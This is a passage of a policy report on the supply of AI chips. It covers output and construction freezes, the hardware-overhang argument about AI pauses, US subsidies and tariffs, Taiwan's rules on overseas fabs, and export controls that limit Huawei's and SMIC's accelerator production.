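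As a rough check, 25% more capacity, 43% more wafers from other products and 25% more computing power per wafer would together multiply output by about 2.2 in 2027, not far below the recent rate of 2.5. The wafers from other products would contribute more to this growth than new capacity.

After a construction freeze, new designs would continue to bring gains after other gains had run out. If new designs raised output by 25% a year after 2029, the stock would reach about 1,520 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and 2,330 million in 2031, instead of the 1,390 million and 1,910 million in the table.

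Arithmetic speed also understates how much work new chips can do. Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the past year, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times. The second measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which have improved faster than arithmetic speed.

### Old chips and the largest users

Keeping chips for longer adds almost nothing to the stock of computing power while output is growing quickly. If output grows 2.5-fold each year, chips more than four years old account for less than 3% of all the computing power ever sold.

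Chip lifetimes matter much more under an output freeze. Suppose fabs add 33 million H100-equivalents every year. If owners scrap each chip after four years, the stock levels off at about 133 million. If they keep chips for six years, it levels off at 200 million. Owners would have good reason to keep chips longer, since scarcity makes old chips more valuable. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year. Even in the four-year case the stock never falls, because it is still growing when the freeze begins. To shrink it, governments would have to push production below the rate at which owners retire chips, or make owners switch chips off.

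The largest AI companies could also keep growing by taking a bigger share of the total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the computing power in operation. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers had less than half of the total. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing which posts and ads people see on social media.

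Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have a fifth of the stock at the end of 2026, or about 11 million H100-equivalents, and governments then freeze output. If the two companies raise their share to half by the end of 2030, they will have about 93 million, which is growth of more than 70% a year. They would have to outbid everyone else for most of the new chips, and Google and Meta, which own about a third of the total, might not want to rent them more. Still, the freeze would probably hurt smaller AI companies and other users before it stopped the leaders from growing.

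### Hardware overhang

Some people who worry about the speed of AI progress oppose a pause because it could create a hardware overhang, meaning stored potential that developers could release quickly once a limit is lifted. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures an overhang by how far leading AI companies could scale up their training if they wanted to and were allowed to.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* sets out the usual argument about overhang. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Hardware improves during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train systems with far more computing power than before. AI might then advance extremely fast, or even jump suddenly, leaving little time to notice and correct problems.

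On this argument, slower chip growth should help, because it leaves developers with fewer chips when the pause ends. In the earlier table, if governments paused the training of more capable models from 2027 to 2029 and left chips alone, the stock could grow sixteenfold during the pause, from 53 million H100-equivalents to 866 million. If they also froze chip output, the stock would not quite triple. If they instead froze only the construction of new fabs, it would still grow sixteenfold, because the freeze wouldn't affect output until the pause was over.

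The sixteenfold figure assumes that companies would keep buying chips as fast as before. They might buy fewer if they couldn't train larger models. But existing models already earn a lot of money and need chips to run, so demand would probably stay strong unless the pause also limited their use.

Slower chip growth could also create an overhang. If governments limited only the output of AI chips, foundries could use the same lines for phone and PC chips, then switch back within months of the limit ending. Foundries might even build extra capacity if they expected the limit to be short. Engineers would also keep improving chip designs and manufacturing processes. If those improvements raised the computing power a wafer could supply by 25% a year, it would nearly double in three years.

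A construction freeze creates much less potential for rapid catch-up when it ends. Companies can then use better designs in the fabs they have, but new fabs still take three to five years to reach full output. Because of these long lead times, the freeze takes effect slowly and its effects fade slowly after it ends.

Estimates of the size of an overhang can differ widely. In a comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader claims that after a three-year pause the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. That would require a fourfold improvement every year. At Epoch AI's rate of 30% a year, the same money would buy only about 2.2 times as much. The commenter then multiplies by another 64 for better algorithms, for a total increase of 4,096 times. With the lower hardware figure, the total is about 140 times. That is still a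 very large jump, but nearly all of it comes from software, which a limit on chips wouldn't stop.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that an overhang would make a pause less useful than it looks from the claim that it would make a pause harmful, which people often confuse. Even if AI caught up completely after a three-year pause, people would have had three more years to prepare. Opponents who say the pause did harm would need to argue that the rapid progress afterwards was dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

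AI might not catch up. Progress might instead resume at its old rate, particularly if developers had to learn step by step how to train much larger models. AI Impacts looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and found none, which is some reason to doubt the argument. However, few technologies rely so heavily on an input that improves as quickly as computer chips and has so many other uses.

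Slower chip growth therefore seems more likely to reduce an overhang than to create one, as long as production slows before or during a pause in training. If governments limited chips but not training, AI companies would use whatever computing power they could get, so little unused capacity would build up for later use. The main exception is a limit on AI chips that lets fabs keep growing by making other chips.

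## Subsidies, tariffs and ownership: how governments steer fab construction

Governments that intervene in fab construction have so far wanted more of it. But they mix three aims, and a policy that serves one may do nothing for the others. A government may want more capacity worldwide, so that chips become cheaper and less scarce. It may want capacity on its own territory, even if the world's total stays the same. It may also want to influence how a fab's owner behaves, and attach conditions to its funding for that purpose. If TSMC builds a fab in Arizona that it would otherwise have built in Taiwan, the United States gains capacity without any increase in the supply of accelerators to AI companies.

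### Grants, loans and tax credits under the CHIPS Act

The United States had about 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022. That year Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which set aside $39 billion for companies that build or expand fabs in the country. By January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the Department of Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects. About 59% of the funding was for advanced logic and 20% for advanced memory. Intel had the largest award ($7.9 billion), followed by TSMC ($6.6 billion, plus up to $5 billion in loans), Micron ($6.4 billion after a later increase) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). The department pays each company as it reaches agreed milestones, the last of which is due in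 2033.

For a large project, a tax credit can be worth far more than the grant. A 2025 law raised the credit from 25% to 35% of the cost of qualifying buildings and tools, but it is available only for fabs whose construction begins before 31 December 2026. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona. If half of that qualified, the credit would be about $46 billion, seven times the company's grant.

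Cheaper construction in the United States doesn't guarantee more construction in total. In the earlier model of a cautious foundry, each unit of capacity cost 35, and building 100 units was more profitable than building 160. Suppose American capacity costs 45 per unit, and a 35% credit reduces this to about 29.

| What the foundry builds | Average profit |
|---|---|
| 100 units in Taiwan | 6,500 |
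| 100 units in the United States | 7,075 |
| 100 units in Taiwan and 60 in the United States | 6,245 |
| 160 units in the United States | 6,820 |

The foundry does best by moving its 100 units to the United States and adding nothing. To get 60 American units on top of 100 in Taiwan, the government would need to offer a credit of more than 44% and deny it for relocated capacity. These numbers are invented, but the real tax credit has no such restriction, so a fab qualifies regardless of where its owner would otherwise have built it.

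The act also requires any company that accepts an award to promise not to materially expand its chipmaking in China for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. If the company breaks the promise, the government can take the money back. The clause adds no capacity anywhere, and it matters most to Samsung and SK Hynix, which both make memory in China.

The Commerce Department signed its first final award in September 2024, two years after the act passed. Several projects had fallen behind schedule by then, and others have since. The dates and reasons below come from the Congressional Research Service.

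| Project | First planned start | Revised start | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install tools |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, later 2027 | Uncertain federal funding caused delay, AI demand then sped it up |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Market demand |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies, environmental review |
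| Amkor, Arizona (packaging) | 2027 | 2028 | Market demand and a larger project, objections from residents |

Some companies had announced their fabs before the act passed and then waited for the money, so the prospect of a subsidy may have slowed a few projects that it later helped to pay for. A subsidy also may not be enough if a fab lacks customers. Intel had the largest award, but in July 2025 it said it might cancel its Ohio project if it couldn't find more customers. It was still building there in June 2026.

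### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to release $8.9 billion in funding to Intel in exchange for 9.9% of the company's shares. Of this, $5.7 billion came from the fab award and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for military chips. The deal freed Intel from the construction milestones in its original award. It also lets the government buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to deter the company from selling its fabs.

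The government's stake in Intel gives the company less incentive to build fabs than the grant it replaced, because Intel gets the money whether or not it finishes them on time. The stake does more to keep an American foundry in business as a possible alternative to TSMC. It could also complicate any later attempt to restrict AI chips, because a limit on output could reduce the value of the government's own shares.

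### Chip tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that tariffs would do more than grants to bring fabs to the United States, but his first chip tariff was narrow. The January 2026 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips but exempted chips for American data centres, research, startups and several other uses. Most accelerators that American AI companies buy are therefore exempt. Malay Mail (2026) describes the duty as a key step in allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, since it applies to certain chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad.

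The proclamation also outlined a second phase, with "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of chips and relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeated the threat in September, saying that companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and the rest should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports that the government had still not published the broader rate in late November. According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, the government also proposed tariffs on 14 economies that month under a different law, exempting chips, servers and most chipmaking tools but with an additional tariff on technology from China.

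Even so, the threat helped produce a deal with Taiwan in January 2026. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, a Taiwanese company building American capacity may import 2.5 times that capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the project is complete, the quota falls to 1.5 times.

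Suppose TSMC is building American capacity for 40,000 wafers a month. During construction, it may import chips from 100,000 wafers a month free of duty. Afterwards, it may import chips from 60,000, and the new fab makes the other 40,000. American customers can still get chips from 100,000 wafers without the tariff, but TSMC now makes 40% of them in the United States. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production* reports Lutnick's claim that Taiwan agreed to move as much as 40% of its chipmaking capacity to the United States. That figure may come from this quota, but the quota doesn't cover chips that Taiwan sells elsewhere, so it doesn't support so broad a claim.

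The incentive could be strong. Above the quota, Taiwanese chips would face a duty of at most 15%, according to UDN. If the chips on a wafer sell for 100, one more wafer of finished American capacity saves the duty on 2.5 wafers, or up to 37.5. TSMC could accept much higher costs in Arizona in return for that saving. However, the extra capacity saves nothing on chips that would have been exempt anyway, and many chips from Taiwan go to companies that assemble servers outside the United States. For those chips, the incentive depends on whether the tariff also covers chips inside imported servers.

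Ending the tariff exemption for data centres would make American data centres more expensive and might reduce demand for accelerators. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, cites an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association that this would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The estimate may be high because the association represents technology companies that would pay the tariff, but the government's reluctance to end the exemption suggests that officials have similar worries. Tariffs can move fabs to the United States, but they are a poor way to increase the world's supply of AI chips.

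### Taiwan's technology rules and Korea's objections

Taiwan wants its companies to keep their newest processes at home, but its rules have changed often. In November 2024 the economy minister, J.W. Kuo, said TSMC could not make 2-nanometre chips abroad, according to Taipei Times (2024). Two months later he called the requirement that overseas fabs stay two generations behind "old-time rules" and said companies should make their own decisions (Taipei Times (2025)).

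Taiwan's legislators then tightened control over investment abroad. Under the revised Industrial Innovation Act, companies need the economy ministry's approval for large foreign investments, and the ministry can impose conditions, according to heise online's *Now official*. The government planned to apply an "N-1" rule, which would let TSMC use a process abroad only if it was at least one generation behind the best in Taiwan. Officials have since backed a stricter "N-2" rule, which would require a gap of two generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*. Taiwan News reports that the National Science and Technology Council has reaffirmed the N-2 rule.

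The N-2 rule's effect depends on how officials count process generations. TSMC expected to have two flagship processes from late 2026, N2P and A16, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. If A16 counts as a generation after N2, N3 is two generations behind, and TSMC may use it at its second Arizona fab in 2027. If N2 and A16 count as one generation, N3 is only one behind, and using it there would break the rule. TSMC is already installing tools at the fab, so it evidently expects to be allowed to use them.

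The rule probably doesn't constrain TSMC much for now. TSMC said in July that it would keep developing its newest processes in Taiwan first, because its researchers have to work closely with its production lines. The rule would matter more if the American government pressed TSMC to start a new process in both places at once.

The United States is putting similar pressure on South Korea, and wants to link tariff relief for Korean companies to what they produce in the United States, as in the Taiwanese deal. Samsung is already building in Texas and SK Hynix in Indiana, but Korea JoongAng Daily argues that memory is harder to move than foundry work, because memory makers keep costs down by concentrating production in very large clusters. The Korean government is planning a new cluster in the Honam region, and a Korean official pointed out that chips are a strategic industry for Korea too. If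 most HBM production stays in Korea, American foundries will still depend on Korean memory to turn their processor dies into accelerators.

### What TSMC's $265 billion in Arizona adds

TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Phoenix in 2020. It later raised its planned spending to $65 billion, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The $265 billion is to pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Only the first fab is in production.

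When Trump and Wei broke ground on the fifth phase on 4 December, Trump put TSMC's total investment in Arizona at $365 billion. TSMC soon explained that the $100 billion Wei had mentioned was the sum from July, which left the total at $265 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Инвестициите на TSMC в Аризона ще са 265 млрд. долара*. The White House stood by $365 billion.

Big announcements can also improve a company's position with the government. Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that federal funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate than some of the existing awards. TSMC's grant was about 10% of the cost when it planned to spend $65 billion, and is 2.5% now that it plans to spend $265 billion, although it has returned none of the money. Samsung's award is about 13% of its planned $37 billion. Samsung would have to announce about $119 billion in total spending to reach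 4% without giving up any of its award. TSMC's totals have no firm timetable, so they don't show how much capacity it will have in any given year.

Trump and Wei each had a reason to explain the expansion as he did. Trump credited his tariffs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*. Wei credited customer demand in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, though he also thanked the administration for its support.

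TSMC probably wanted more capacity even without government support, since it announced its first Arizona fab two years before the CHIPS Act and brought the second forward because of AI demand. Government support seems to have had more influence on where it built. TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax cut would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The tax credit may also have affected the timing of the December ceremony, which took place 27 days before the deadline for starting construction.

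Construction in Arizona hasn't simply replaced construction in Taiwan, where TSMC is also expanding. But while EUV tools are scarce, installing one in Phoenix leaves one fewer for Tainan. Subsidies could have added more to the world's capacity in 2023 and 2024, when toolmakers and builders could have supplied more than TSMC bought, but the CHIPS Act's first final awards came at the end of that period. For the next few years, the Arizona fabs will probably change where TSMC makes its chips much more than how many it makes. The effect on fabs that open in the 2030s is harder to judge, because toolmakers will have had time to expand.

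The site will also depend on Taiwan for a long time. TSMC needed experienced workers from Taiwan to install tools in its first Arizona fab, and each new process will start in Taiwan. TSMC's two packaging plants in Arizona are still only planned, and Amkor's packaging plant nearby won't start production before 2028. Until enough packaging lines open, many processor dies made in Phoenix will have to cross the Pacific to be packaged into accelerators.

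Trump said in October that the United States would have close to half of "the chip business in a very short order", according to The Sentinel's *US President Donald Trump unveils Major US Chip Investments*. If he meant capacity, and the country starts with 10% of the world's total, it would need nine times its current capacity to reach half, even if no other country added any. New fabs take too long to build for this to happen soon.

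### Attaching AI conditions to public money

As a condition of these subsidies, governments could require fabs to report how many accelerator dies they make and for whom, or to accept orders only for chips with certain security features. Researchers have proposed both reporting and security features, but mostly as general rules for chip companies or as conditions of export. The Congressional Research Service lists options for Congress such as faster reviews, training and support for older kinds of chip, but no conditions of this kind. It also doesn't describe an AI condition in any award, though it doesn't list every contract term.

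The China clause is a useful precedent because it covers a recipient's behaviour outside the subsidised fab. An AI condition would need to do the same, because if it covered only TSMC's Arizona site, the company could report every wafer made there without disclosing the much larger number it makes in Taiwan.

A foundry could supply production figures fairly easily, since it already counts its wafers and knows who ordered them. Customers would object if competitors might see the figures, so the government would have to keep them secret. Security features would be harder to require through a foundry, because Nvidia, Google and other designers decide what goes into their chips. TSMC could refuse to make a design that lacked the features, but it would risk losing the order to a foundry that didn't require them.

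The government's bargaining power is also limited. It has already signed the main awards, and TSMC's grant is small compared with its cash reserves. Companies that dislike a condition can turn down the money or try to renegotiate, as Intel did to get out of its milestones. The tax credit is worth more, but Congress would have to change the law to add conditions to it. The obvious time to do so would be when extending the credit beyond 2026.

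Tariff relief might give the government more influence, because companies will need it every year and it also covers chips from Taiwan. The government has to know a company's American capacity to calculate its quota. The January proclamation also allows officials to require certificates showing how importers will use their chips. Officials could combine these records to estimate how many accelerators enter American data centres. The records would not cover chips that go elsewhere, and the government would lose this source of information if it later dropped the tariffs.

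### The case for and against spreading out the fabs

The main argument for moving fabs out of Taiwan is that a war or a Chinese blockade could cut off most of the world's supply of new advanced chips. Fabs in Arizona would reduce the loss, but not by much unless packaging and memory were also available outside Taiwan.

Spreading fabs across more places could make it harder to limit AI chips later. A cap works only if every government with enough fabs to undermine it agrees, and each new location may add a government with jobs and tax revenue to protect. This objection is weaker for Arizona than elsewhere. The United States would have to agree to any serious limit anyway, because its companies design most accelerators and make much of the equipment in fabs. More production at home would let it enforce a limit under its own laws, but would also make it easier for it to break one. TSMC's advanced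 fab in Japan is a clearer example of the problem, because it might add a government whose consent matters.

Many people in Taiwan also fear losing the "silicon shield", the protection they think the island's fabs provide. They think China would hesitate to attack a supplier it needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend one. The American reason weakens as US customers come to rely on fabs in Arizona. The N-2 rule is meant to preserve it by keeping the best processes in Taiwan. The quota deal also preserves some of it, because a company that uses its full allowance will still make 60% of its duty-free chips for the American market outside the United States.

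The shield theory is untested, and the United States has other reasons to care about Taiwan. Taiwan might also have lost some American goodwill if it had refused to build abroad. The USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* explicitly links Taiwan's favourable treatment under the chip tariffs to its security alignment with the United States. By investing in Arizona, Taiwan may be exchanging some of the protection it gets from being indispensable for closer ties with its main protector. It can't easily undo this, because the fabs will stay in Arizona even if American policy changes.

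## Denying a rival the means to make chips

The United States pays companies to build fabs at home while trying to keep China from equipping its own. It uses export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods or services abroad without a licence. Export controls require only the cooperation of China's suppliers, whereas a limit on AI chips that bound every country would require China's consent.

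Some controls limit which finished chips, such as Nvidia's best GPUs, Chinese companies can buy. They take effect within months, but they also send Chinese buyers to Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. Controls on tools, memory and foundry services limit how many accelerators Huawei can make to fill those orders.

### What each control takes away

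A country can make only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows, so a control works fastest on an input that is already in short supply.

| Withheld product or service | Effect on output | Time before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other tools | Fewer new lines for logic and memory | Years |
| Servicing and spare parts | Fewer wafers and working dies from installed tools | Months to years |
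| Design software | Weaker or later designs, same number of wafers | A year or more |
| HBM | Fewer memory stacks | Until stockpiles run out |
| Foreign foundries | No dies from abroad | Months, unless the buyer has a stockpile |

ASML has never sold an EUV tool to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes its 7-nanometre chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion tools, which use light of a longer wavelength and focus it through a film of water. One exposure can't print such fine lines, so SMIC uses multipatterning, which splits the pattern for a layer into several parts and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure uses machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so SMIC gets fewer wafers from each tool and fewer working dies from each wafer.

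Tools also need regular maintenance and spare parts. If a machine runs 60% of the time instead of 90%, it processes a third fewer wafers. A ban on servicing can therefore reduce a fab's existing output, not just stop it from growing as a ban on sales of new tools does.

Controls on chip design software have played a smaller part. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers that they needed licences to sell it to China, then dropped the requirement in July as part of a trade deal. Engineers can keep using the software they have, but they need updates to design for a new manufacturing process.

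### The rules since 2020

In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC by claiming authority over chips that foreign fabs make with American tools or software. This is known as the foreign direct product rule, and many later controls depend on it.

The broader controls began in October 2022. The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of tools for fabs that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. It also barred Americans from supporting such fabs without a licence, so American toolmakers withdrew their engineers.

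Two of the five largest toolmakers, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, could still sell much of what the American companies could not. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of tool in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines that September. The Dutch government added two older models a year later. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more types of tool and to HBM, including stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix.

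According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the tool controls have changed little since then. The United States bars its toolmakers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei found a way around the ban on using TSMC. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

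CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so two million dies could make a million accelerators, or 750,000 if a quarter failed during packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 accelerators of all kinds in 2025. Orders through one intermediary may therefore have provided about a year's supply of processor dies.

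In January 2025 the Commerce Department made foundries responsible for checking such orders. They must now presume that a logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. The presumption no longer applies if the designer has official approval, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, while a phone processor has around 20 billion. The packaging company's check matters because a buyer could otherwise order small dies and join several in one accelerator.

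The rule makes a repeat of the Sophgo case harder, but it came too late to affect the dies that Huawei already had.

### Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. It reached this figure by working out how many accelerators each of Huawei's likely sources of memory could supply, then adding up the results.

| Accelerator | Number | Source of memory |
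|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese company |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these accelerators depend on foreign HBM. Half use no HBM, which is how Huawei copes with the shortage. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, so Huawei designed it for reading a user's prompt, where arithmetic speed matters most. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

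Sales data give a partial check on the 1.5 million figure. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Reuters (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, a steep increase, though the 950DT was due to enter mass production in those months.

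Huawei's share of computing power is much smaller than its share of chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% at the upper end of the estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours the controls, also estimated 4% for 2026, generously assuming that Huawei would make two million accelerators. It expected the figure to fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production, because Nvidia is growing faster.

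Both estimates leave out other Chinese designers. Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about two-thirds as many accelerators as Huawei in the first half of the year. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, Chinese companies would supply about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That would be about 6% of Nvidia's output, or roughly 5% of everything American companies design if the world adds about 33 million H100-equivalents this year. These figures measure peak arithmetic speed, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the gap wider in practice.

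SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and that it will reach 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets far fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does on a similar process. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, while a comparable chip at TSMC takes three.

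Huawei has adapted its designs to these low yields by making its dies smaller. Yield falls exponentially as die area increases, and the 950's two dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the 910C. If SMIC's wafers averaged one defect in every four square centimetres, 19% of the larger dies would work, compared with 37% of the smaller ones. A wafer would then supply about 15 good large dies or 53 good small ones, and the small ones would provide twice as much working silicon in total.

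At that yield, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 3,400 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. At half that yield, they would take 11%. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, but the supply of logic wafers evidently does not limit Huawei in 2026.

HBM is the tighter limit, and reports of China's progress conflict. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and has sent samples to Huawei. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites industry sources who thought mass production was unlikely before the end of the year. Notebookcheck reports that CXMT has begun trial production of the more advanced HBM3E, with negligible yields so far. Even HBM3E would leave CXMT about two generations behind the Korean makers. If the sceptics are right, the 240,000 accelerators with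 Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part of the 2026 estimate.

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly but still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. In 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and nine times as much computing power for each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would limit Huawei to about 1% of the total computing power Nvidia produces. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much HBM as Nvidia, but its weaker processors would still limit it to about 11% of Nvidia's total.

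**Domestic EUV.** Chinese-made AI processors will probably stay weaker than the best foreign ones for as long as China lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV tools until after 2030. It thinks that until then, SMIC can't get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process, which fits about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC's best.

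### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers want to close the gap between their own rules and those of their allies. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) to do this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV tools to any fab in China. It would also ban almost all tools, parts and servicing for five companies: SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, the foundry Hua Hong and the flash-memory maker YMTC. A later amendment removed a similar ban on cryogenic etching tools.

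The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' tools. The bill allows a waiver if talks need more time, according to the office of Senator Ricketts, a sponsor (2026). It would also let American and allied companies keep running their fabs in China, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

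CXMT may be the most important company on the list, although most of the debate is about lithography and SMIC. SMIC already has far more advanced-node wafers than Huawei needs for its current volume of accelerators. CXMT is the main Chinese source of the memory that Huawei lacks, and until now it has faced fewer restrictions than SMIC.

In July the bill and two others were set to enter the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The other two were the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict sales of finished chips to China, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills, even though several conservative groups supported them.

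*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bills gained support in November, when Congress began to look harder at Nvidia's sales to China.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, this was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's ban on servicing, so that ASML and other companies could service restricted tools with American permission. The package still had to pass both houses and get the president's signature, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

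The AI company Anthropic supports all three bills. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, in September because ITI was lobbying against the bills. ITI said the bills "undermine the American tech stack" and would weaken American companies in world markets.

OpenAI's position was less clear. Congressional aides and lobbyists said it had stopped pushing for chip controls by October, according to *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). In November it privately told lawmakers that it supported tighter controls on both chips and chipmaking tools, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* (Kasanmascheff).

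### Whether denial works

The argument for denying China the means to make chips has four premises:

1. China can't replace the foreign tools and memory for years.
2. The countries that supply them will enforce the controls.
3. If China makes fewer accelerators, its AI will be weaker.
4. The delay is worth what it costs.

Stockpiles can delay the effect of a ban, but how long they last depends on the product. Each accelerator with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses up several stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's old stockpile will be gone by the end of 2026. But a lithography machine can print wafers for decades with maintenance.

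Analysts at Bernstein thought the original MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced capacity and make it almost impossible to maintain its chipmaking tools, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Now that companies may apply for servicing licences, the effect depends on how many the government grants. Even a complete freeze would leave SMIC able to make about 60,000 advanced wafers a month, many times what Huawei's accelerators need.

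China can also develop its own tools. It has made the least progress in lithography, where Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any fab uses the most advanced Chinese scanner in production. It may develop HBM tools sooner, because Naura and two other Chinese companies are already working on machines to assemble the stacks. The claim that China can't replace foreign suppliers for years is therefore strong for EUV but weaker for HBM, which now limits China's output.

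The allies have their own reasons to resist. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Senator Ricketts's office says that when American companies stop selling a tool, allied companies supply it instead. The United States can pressure ASML because the company makes its EUV light source in San Diego, but too much pressure might encourage foreign toolmakers to avoid American parts.

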